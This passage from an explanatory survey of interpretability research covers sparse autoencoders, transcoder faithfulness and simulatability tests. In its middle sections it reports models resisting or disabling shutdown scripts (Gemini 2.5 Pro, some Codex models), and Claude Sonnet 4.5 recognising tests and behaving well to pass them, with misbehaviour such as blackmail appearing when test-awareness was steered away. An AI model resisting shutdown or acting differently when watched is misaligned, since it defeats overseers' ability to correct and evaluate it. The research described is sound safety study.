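### Whether a person could grasp the full explanation

Hendrycks, who helped introduce representation engineering, and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a complete account of a large model may be out of reach. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If such a short account were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

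Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compression loses the edge cases, where the risks often are. They would rather study models as meteorologists study the weather, through large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules. They also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

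A programmer using a debugger can fix one fault without understanding the whole program. Similarly, the argument that models are too large to understand applies to explaining everything a model does, but a correction usually concerns one behaviour. This reply is weaker when the goal is to rule out a behaviour such as scheming.

The argument about edge cases also applies to steering. A vector contains only one number for each activation in a layer, so it leaves out far more of the model than a circuit does. Hendrycks and Hiscott can accept this because they don't offer representation engineering as a complete description. They propose setting safety objectives, measuring how well the model's representations meet them, and adjusting the representations to meet them better. The case for a correction then depends on how good the measurements are.

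Their judgement that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. Potts lists several discoveries that improved models. One is the induction head, a component that continues patterns from earlier in a text. Its discovery led to better versions of a rival to the transformer.

### Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders

Some of the best evidence for the pragmatists came from researchers who had hoped for a different result. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn to represent a layer's activations with a small number of active features, from which they can approximately reconstruct the activations. The team had spent much of 2024 on the technique and wanted to know whether it helped with a task that mattered outside interpretability.

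They chose to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a classifier that relied on a few meaningful features to be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on jailbreaks absent from that data.

Instead, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. No single feature from the autoencoder could fit even the training data, and classifiers that used about 20 features could fit it but did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

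The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing an accidental difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. A feature for question marks separated the two very well because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also expose such patterns.

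Smith and colleagues say this experiment alone would not have made them change direction, but other teams had reported similarly disappointing results, including with steering and with making models forget information. Detecting harmful intent is also a different task from correcting a model.

Later work may explain the poor results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), argue that the technique is still valuable for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, even if it is less useful for acting on known ones.

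### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind write that they had spent too long improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations. They could measure the error precisely but had no idea how small it needed to be for the technique to be useful.

Nanda and colleagues now start from a goal that matters for future AI systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Then they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that should track progress towards that goal. For example, researchers can give a model a hidden aim and see whether colleagues who don't know it can find it. Nanda and colleagues would reject a proxy task if success on it would not convince them that they had made progress towards the goal. They also warn against optimising too hard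 for the proxy. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Proponents' leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The company's tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When the team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector.

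Nanda and colleagues stress that the team managed this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. But that also makes the 8% harder to interpret, because the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour and so caused some of what the team observed. Nanda and colleagues don't believe this happened, though they say researchers must check for it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so Lindsey's team had to investigate further to understand what was happening. The steering also improved only the audit, and the misbehaviour it revealed still had to be corrected.

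The team's other rule is to try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, they began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out complicated methods, including full reverse-engineering, but they want researchers to show that simpler ones fall short.

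### Judging interpretability by what it adds

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, turn this preference into a standard for the whole field. They call a piece of research actionable if its insights about a model guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve some purpose beyond interpretability. When the decision is to change a model's output, they would judge the research by its gain over ordinary methods:

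gain = (result using the insight) − (result using the best simpler method)

Steering can be compared with a simpler method, such as a better prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). If steering prevented 90% of a model's harmful answers and a better prompt prevented 88%, the gain from steering over the prompt would be two percentage points.

A mechanistic explanation can do well by this standard if it allows a correction that simpler methods can't match. Orgad and colleagues list surgical edits among the most promising uses of interpretability, but say these are "not yet fully practical". They would also check that changing the identified components has the predicted effect, that the finding holds in other models and settings, and that the model keeps its unrelated abilities. They don't expect exploratory research to pay off immediately.

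Critics think the standard would still distort the field. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that researchers who look inside models face the same test as users of simpler methods, even though they have to do extra work. The research that survives will be the research that beats the simpler methods, which may not be the research that produces understanding. A commenter on Nanda's post made the similar point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

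### Fixes that stop working

The most serious objection is that a fix can fail without warning if nobody knows why it worked. Gao made this part of his defence of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The shutdown experiment is a mild example. The DeepMind team solved the problem in Gemini with a clearer instruction, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. The DeepMind team could only speculate that models specialised for programming tend to treat the shutdown script as a coding puzzle.

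Pragmatists reply that nobody has a complete explanation of a large model, and that a partial one can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues no longer believe that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. They expect the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, so methods tested now have a reasonable chance of working on them. They argue that if those systems turn out to be very different, almost all experimental safety research will suffer, and much of what mechanistic researchers have learned won't transfer either.

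They also don't want to rely on any one method. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques to cover the rest. Nanda's team tells researchers to keep trying to break their own methods and to test them under new conditions.

This is a good reply for faults that developers can observe and can tolerate seeing more than once. If a lender's fix stops working after an update, regular testing will reveal it, and an engineer can try something else. Testing protects much less if the first failure would be disastrous, or if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

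## Whether matching outputs means matching mechanisms

Regular testing and measuring a surrogate's fidelity both check what a model does. The four positions disagree about how much we can learn from either about what happens inside the model. The loan networks show that a perfect match in outputs doesn't guarantee a match in mechanism, since one rule described all three. But a transcoder has to match the output of every layer, which is much harder than matching final answers and might force it to copy the model's steps.

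*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its mechanism. A mechanistically faithful explanation both matches the model's results and describes the steps the model takes to reach them. Olah thinks this concern became more pressing when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder is meant to describe how the layer computes its output, and it can be wrong about this even when its features are readable and its error is low.

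### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's example is a layer whose computation is known exactly. It returns the absolute value of each number in its input, using two units per number:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If x is −0.4, the first unit gives 0, the second gives 0.4, and the output is 0.4. In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data easily learns the same two units.

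Olah then added one input, p, many times over. It has a 1 in each of its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. With p making up just 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that responds to p and produces p. With convenient numbers, we can write this feature as

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and let it add its value to each of the first three outputs. On p the feature equals 3 − 2 = 1, so the outputs are 1, 1 and 1, which is correct. The transcoder also tilts its ordinary features for these three positions so that they stay silent on p.

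The error stays low because it is an average over the training inputs. The answer on p is right, and the new feature is off on nearly all other inputs because the first three numbers rarely add up to more than 2. If each of these numbers is nonzero one time in ten, their sum exceeds 2 on about two in 100,000 random inputs.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising p, because the memorised solution needs only one active feature on p, while the ordinary solution needs three. If p makes up a share r of the data and each active feature adds λ to the penalty, memorising p lowers the average penalty per input by 2rλ. This fits Olah's finding that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty determined whether such features formed.

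The original layer has no unit for p. Someone who read the transcoder would conclude that the model had memorised this input, but an engineer who tried to delete that memory would not find it.

### Matching slopes as well as values

The memorised feature gives the right output at p for the wrong reason, and small changes to p expose it:

| Change to p | Change in the layer's first three outputs | Change in the transcoder's |
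|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ by 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Raise x₁, x₂ and x₃ by 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Raise x₁ and lower x₂ by 0.1 | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The Jacobian, J, is the grid of slopes that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. For the three positions in p, the layer's grid has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder's grid has a 1 in all nine places. Olah adds a term to the training objective that penalises the difference:

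‖J(layer) − J(transcoder)‖² = the sum of the squared differences between slopes

Here the penalty is 6, since six slopes are 1 and should be 0. Computing the whole grid for a large layer would take a lot of computation, so Olah picks a random direction v and compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small step in that direction. If each entry of v is +1 or −1, the squared difference is 12 when all three signs agree and 4 when they don't. The average over all eight directions is again 6, so a random sample of directions can estimate the full penalty without computing the whole grid.

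With this term added, the memorised feature disappeared, although the features for the three positions stayed slightly tilted. Olah calls the method a promising direction and his note very preliminary. One problem is that a transcoder might match the slopes artificially, by creating features that are barely active but have large slopes. Another problem is superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the layer's slopes will include traces of those other things, and a transcoder that matched the slopes perfectly would reproduce these traces.

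### Missing steps

The absolute-value layer computes its answer in one step, but in a deeper network, a transcoder can also leave steps out. The risk is greatest for the cross-layer transcoders used in circuit tracing, whose features can write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits.

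The demonstration uses a network that decides whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If c = 1 and d = −1 as well, then g = 1 and h = 0, so the sum is 2 and i is 1. When only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and i is 0.

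A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table: four first-layer features each activated for one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output.

If an engineer sets e to 0 for the input in the example, the sum in the network drops to 1 and i becomes 0. In the transcoder's circuit, i doesn't depend on e. So although the circuit reproduces every output, it wrongly predicts that i will stay at 1 after this edit.

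The penalty on active features encourages such shortcuts. Once a feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of the feature's output vectors when they are concatenated into one. Four vectors of length 1 concatenate into a vector of length √4 = 2, so one feature that writes to four layers incurs half the penalty of four features that each write to one. Transcoders trained separately for each layer can't use this shortcut, and in the same experiment they recovered the second step.

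The evidence from real language models is weaker because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two types also gave different accounts of how the open model Gemma 2 2B recalls the word "sell" in a standard software licence. In the per-layer account, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling. In the cross-layer account, the recall looked like pure memorisation. When the researchers steered against the verb features, the model wrote "selling" instead, and a similar change occurred in a made-up licence. This suggests that the model uses general grammar here, though the researchers accept that the cross-layer account could still be right.

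The Dallas experiment also used a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder's bias towards hiding intermediate steps gives no particular reason to doubt the "Texas" step, which interventions on the original model also supported. The more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the same graph is more doubtful, because a transcoder could produce such a route by merging two steps.

### What a low reconstruction error rewards

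Researchers can test a transcoder by how well it reconstructs a layer's output, or by putting it in place of the layer and measuring how much the model's predictions change. The two tests can rank transcoders differently. Suppose a layer produces two numbers and later layers use only the first. One transcoder gets the first number wrong by 0.3 and the second exactly right. Another gets the first exactly right and the second wrong by 1. The first transcoder has a much lower squared error (0.09 compared with 1), but only the second leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

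In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found something similar in real models. They compared transcoders with a cruder substitute for a layer, which keeps roughly the 50 most active neurons, switches off the rest and applies a learned linear correction. In Gemma 3 4B, another open model, the neurons reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but changed the model's predictions less. Adding more terms to the correction improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because their correction was trained using the model's predictions as well as the reconstruction error.

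Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared slopes, as Olah suggests. On a scale where 1 means that two Jacobians point the same way, a transcoder for one layer of Gemma scored about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from features that closely resembled individual neurons, and the other features together scored about 0.05. Superposition may explain part of the shortfall, but the other features were also unstable. When they trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron directions, counting positive and negative activations separately.

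In a test on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the neuron-like features cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing other features that wrote to the same part of the activations had no strong effect. Transcoders still have advantages. For particular two-word phrases, they had a feature that responded to the phrase about 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. It is uncertain whether the model itself represents these phrases separately.

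Preliminary evidence from cross-layer transcoders suggests the same conclusion as the Boolean example. In two open transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

A description in English can have the same weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the reward for both copies. In Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The paper points out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. To keep the text readable, the training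 starts from summaries that Claude wrote and penalises departures from their style.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify an activation and still misdescribe what it does. Their example is a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the claim about bad news with a false one would change the reconstruction score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

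*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this objection. The researchers trained two of these systems on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's honest guesses about what the model was thinking and the other from deliberately false ones. After training, the systems captured 70% and 68% of the variation, respectively. A Claude model judged 7.6% of the first system's claims about the text to be plausible, and 0.7% of the second's. The false descriptions used to start the second system had usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for most of the reconstruction. Both systems were small, and Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on plausibility, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible. However, it captured 61% of the variation, less than either Qwen system.

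### Agreeing on answers and agreeing on reasons

Outsiders can't usually train a transcoder on a closed model, so they may study an open model and assume it works similarly. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models. On the yes-or-no questions of the BoolQ benchmark, the median squared correlation between models was 0.718 for their leanings toward yes or no and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, which suggests that models are much more similar in their answers than in the evidence they base them on.

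Part of this gap comes from mixing questions with different answers. Suppose half the questions have the answer yes. Two models lean towards yes by 3 on those and towards no by 3 on the others. Each model also has random variation of its own, with a variance of 1.6, which is unrelated to the other model's. Over all the questions, the squared correlation is

(9 / (9 + 1.6))² ≈ 0.72

It is zero among the questions whose answer is yes. These models agree only on the answers, and they score as well as the median pair in the study.

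Deleting a sentence doesn't give models credit for this kind of agreement. If a model's leaning is 3 + u with the full prompt and 3 + u′ without the sentence, the effect of the deletion is (3 + u) − (3 + u′) = u − u′. The 3 has cancelled out. A fairer comparison therefore looks at questions with the same correct answer:

| Questions | Agreement on leanings | Agreement on effects of deletion |
|---|---|---|
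| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears when the answer is held fixed. The gap reverses when both models are right, but this is harder to interpret because keeping only the questions on which both models lean the correct way narrows the range of leanings, which can lower a correlation by itself.

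The models still differ in what they rely on. Repeated deletion measurements agreed at 0.913 or higher, so noise can't explain scores around 0.43. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168. The open models' average attention patterns agreed closely, with a median of 0.904, but one model's attention was almost no help in predicting the effects of deletions in another.

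A surrogate of this kind can be useful for some questions and poor for others. Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o for 82% of the questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, and for 47% of the others. Even perfect agreement about deletions would show only that the two models respond alike to changes in their input.

### Counting rival explanations

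For a small enough network, researchers can count the explanations that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85 circuits, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

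They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for them in the network:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (B and not A) or (A and not B)

The two algorithms compute the same answers differently. When both inputs are false, the two halves of the first algorithm evaluate to false and true, while both halves of the second evaluate to false. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to locate the algorithms in the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each. Both algorithms therefore passed the internal test that supporters of causal abstraction most often use, so looking inside the network with this test did not settle which one it implements.

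As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and none of their networks had only one. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because less of the network was left for each. This gives some hope that language models, which do many things at once, will have fewer readings. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

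Some of these circuits are compatible, because running a circuit by itself shows only that it is sufficient for the behaviour, and a network can contain several sufficient circuits, as loan network 2 does. XOR is also an easy test because it has only four basic inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. That is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on how to make the change someone wants. If two circuits point to different neurons, an engineer needs more evidence to decide which neurons to change.

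### Checking the substitute against the original

The main defense of transcoders is that matching every layer leaves much less room for error than matching the final output. Olah compares this to sorting. Two programs can sort a list by very different methods, but if one has to match the other's memory after every step, the methods are probably the same. His counterexample needed a repeated input and a sparsity penalty to get around this constraint. This defense is stronger for per-layer transcoders than for cross-layer ones, which can produce a later layer's output without using that layer's input.

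Researchers can also use a substitute to predict the effect of an intervention, then make that intervention on the original and compare the results. Both of the faulty transcoders above would fail this check. A single run with x₁ slightly higher than in p would reveal the fault in the transcoder for the absolute-value layer, and a run with e set to 0 would do the same for the Boolean network's.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked one of their English descriptions in this way. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the line break mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbits to mice, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They added the difference to the original model's activations at the line break. The steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" becoming the most common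 endings. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, but they say the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They say the same of the Dallas experiment. The check in that experiment is only partly independent of the transcoder. A transcoder that misrepresented the model would tend to predict effects that didn't appear, but the features that the researchers manipulated came from the transcoder itself.

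Interventions can also mislead if they disturb too much of the model. Circuit scores like the one for OpenAI's sparse transformers have this risk because they replace everything outside the circuit. Suppose a circuit contains a unit that is active when s + c is more than 4, where c comes from outside the circuit and is normally 3. If s is 2, the unit is active in the intact model and stays active if the researcher replaces c with its average, but it becomes inactive if she replaces c with 0. The circuit's score then depends on which replacement she chooses.

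Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They took circuits that automated methods had found for four language-model tasks and compared them in pairs of equal size. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better standard score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. For one task, completing a year with a later year, they also made circuits by altering a known circuit. The ranking by score was wrong in 4.4% of these pairs when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros.

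Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent errors and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the intact model's signals. This is good evidence that the altered context contributed to those errors. But they identified the better circuit by its answers, again with signals from outside the circuit replaced. Their figures therefore show how often two measures of output disagree, but not how often choosing a circuit by its score gives the wrong mechanism.

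### A test that would settle the matter

Researchers could find out how far matching outputs is evidence of matching mechanisms by testing many substitutes for the same model:

1. They would start with a model whose mechanism they know. One candidate is the testbed in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), whose MLP layers combine a small number of active features from a fixed set, so researchers can compare what a method finds with the true features. In its tests, transcoders recovered these features better than sparse autoencoders in every configuration.
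2. They would train many substitutes for it, using different methods, penalties and random starting points, and keep those that match its outputs equally well.
3. For each substitute, they would fix in advance which of its parts correspond to which activations in the original. Otherwise a flexible enough translation could make almost any substitute look right.
4. They would look for internal interventions on which the substitutes disagree, such as setting e to 0 in the Boolean network, and record each prediction before trying the intervention on the original. To avoid context distortion, they would change one thing at a time and leave the rest of the model running normally.

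If substitutes that match the outputs equally well all predict the interventions accurately, a good match is strong evidence about the mechanism, at least for models of that type. If their accuracy varies widely, a good match doesn't establish the mechanism, and people who want to edit a model have to test a substitute's predictions about interventions directly. Researchers could then repeat the last three steps on an ordinary language model, where they wouldn't know the true mechanism but could still measure what each intervention does.

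## Which explanations predict behaviour in new cases

Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do may not care whether a surrogate works the same way. A surrogate that closely matches the model's outputs is enough for inputs like those already tested, but researchers disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Supporters of surrogates expect a good imitation to stay accurate on most of these, while many researchers who study models' internal workings think that predicting unfamiliar behaviour requires evidence from inside the model.

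### Measuring what an explanation adds

The usual measure is simulatability, which is how well a person or another model can predict the explained model's outputs with the help of the explanation. *ConSim* (2025) describes a three-phase test. The predictor first reads a description of the task and perhaps a general explanation of the model. It then studies examples of the model's decisions, which may come with explanations. Finally, it predicts the model's decisions on new inputs without explanations, because explaining a decision would reveal it.

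*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines a counterfactual test of explanations. A person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then infers what the model would do with a different input, or declines to guess. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant "because her debts exceed half her income". A reader can infer that it would also refuse her if she earned less, but not what it would do if she had no debts. The explanation is precise if such inferences are correct, and general if it supports inferences about many different applicants.

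A high score can come from the predictor's own knowledge. If a lender approves 90% of applicants, someone who always guesses "approved" is right 90% of the time without any explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) therefore subtracts a baseline:

gain = (accuracy with the input and the explanation) − (accuracy with the input alone)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 90% to 92%, the gain is two percentage points. The method also checks whether the predictor could get the answer from the explanation alone, as it could from "we refused her because she did not qualify".

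The baseline matters even more when the predictor is a language model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models to predict the decisions of text classifiers. The classifiers got half the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%. Even if they predicted all of the classifier's correct decisions, they must also have predicted at least 40% of its errors, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

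Adding explanations slightly improved the results of three of the four predictors and worsened those of the fourth. The quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons as the classes, one method described dentists with words such as "teeth" and another with words such as "professor", yet their average scores were equal. Hiding the class names removed the shortcut of relying on them but created another, because the best-scoring explanation then simply revealed which class each hidden label stood for.

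Explanations also help stronger predictors less than weaker ones. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked two language models to predict another model's answers to altered yes-no questions. Seeing that model's own explanation raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Human participants also predicted more accurately with the explanations.

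### Ten examples and a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for examining a model's internals add anything to what an investigator can learn from outside. They trained 720 copies of the small open model Gemma 2 2B, each to follow its own hidden decision tree. The decisions concerned buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each input had ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each tree used between one and four of them to reach a yes-or-no answer.

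For each studied model, a language model acting as an investigator received ten random inputs with the studied model's answers. Some investigators also received the output of one tool applied to the same ten inputs. Each investigator wrote down its guess at the rule the studied model was following, and a second language model applied that rule to 90 other inputs.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a third of the models to give their true reasons and a third to give false ones, which named only fields that the tree did not use. The rest were not trained to give reasons. One investigator could read the models' reasons. The researchers obtained these by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because".

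This design deals with a flaw in many earlier tests. If an investigator can learn the rule just by asking, a tool may seem useful only because nobody asked. Zhong and colleagues prove that, for the best possible predictor,

gain from the tool ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information about the model's answer that the tool adds to the new input, the examples and the explanation. If I is 0.02 (in nats, the natural unit of information), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

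The table shows the percentage of new answers that investigators predicted correctly. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

| Added to the ten examples | No trained explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
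| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Adding a truthful explanation helped most, raising accuracy by 8.8 points, while a false one lowered it by 1.9. Gradients and relevance patching were the only tools that helped consistently. Gradients measure how much the answer would shift if each part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching is a related method that also scores each field's contribution. The other tools, including circuit tracing and the logit lens, made little difference or did slight harm. The logit lens converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce if the model stopped there.

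To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several tools gave each field. Whether the hidden rule used a field accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but about 2% in scores from the logit lens. Which field was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens mostly showed that the model represented a field, such as the car's colour, rather than whether that field affected the decision.

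The successful tools need access to the model's internals, but they estimate the effect of changing its input. An investigator might learn much the same thing by changing one field at a time and running the model again. Investigators couldn't do this in the experiment because the ten inputs were random. As a next step, Zhong and colleagues suggest letting investigators choose their own inputs.

The last row of the table also favours imitation. It shows the result for a program that never looks inside the model and takes a vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples. When the models gave false explanations, this program came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. It had the advantage of being built for decision trees, and a real investigator might not know to expect them. Still, a surrogate of the right form achieved much of the benefit of looking inside the model.

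The tools helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples, relevance patching led by about ten points where the models gave no explanation or a false one, and its lead shrank as examples were added. With ten examples and no trained explanation, it led by only 4.7 points in predicting answers but by 16.8, on a 100-point scale, in identifying which fields mattered. A tree that uses four fields has 16 branches, and ten examples cover at most ten of them. Knowing the right fields does not reveal the answers on the remaining branches, and accuracy on four-field trees was only 60.8% even with relevance patching.

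### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

The new inputs in *Pando* came from the same source as the examples. Predicting behaviour is harder when the new inputs differ in kind from the examples. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, using strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified each network and compared the simplified version with the original on familiar and unfamiliar strings.

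One simplification kept only the few directions along which the activations that control attention varied most. With four directions, the simplified network almost always gave the same answer as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so someone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

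A smaller case shows how this can happen. To choose the next closing bracket, a network can look for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Suppose a simplified version records only whether a depth is odd or even. The two agree on every string nested at most two deep, since only depth 1 is odd and only depth 2 is even. But after

( [ { } ]

the next bracket should be ")", which closes depth 1. The simplified version looks for the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth, finds the "{" at depth 3, and answers "}". Friedman and colleagues did find that odd and even depths had opposite signs along one of the main directions in their networks. They conclude that simplification had kept coarse features like this one and lost the finer detail that the networks needed for new patterns.

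A simplification may lose details that the network represents weakly, even if they matter to its decisions. In a network from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping two directions was enough to preserve an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues replaced the spread of attention with a rule that attends only to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified network matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. In another experiment, they trained networks on Java code and simplified individual attention heads. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but there was no such gap for Java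 code with deeper nesting. All the networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

### Internal explanations that do not transfer

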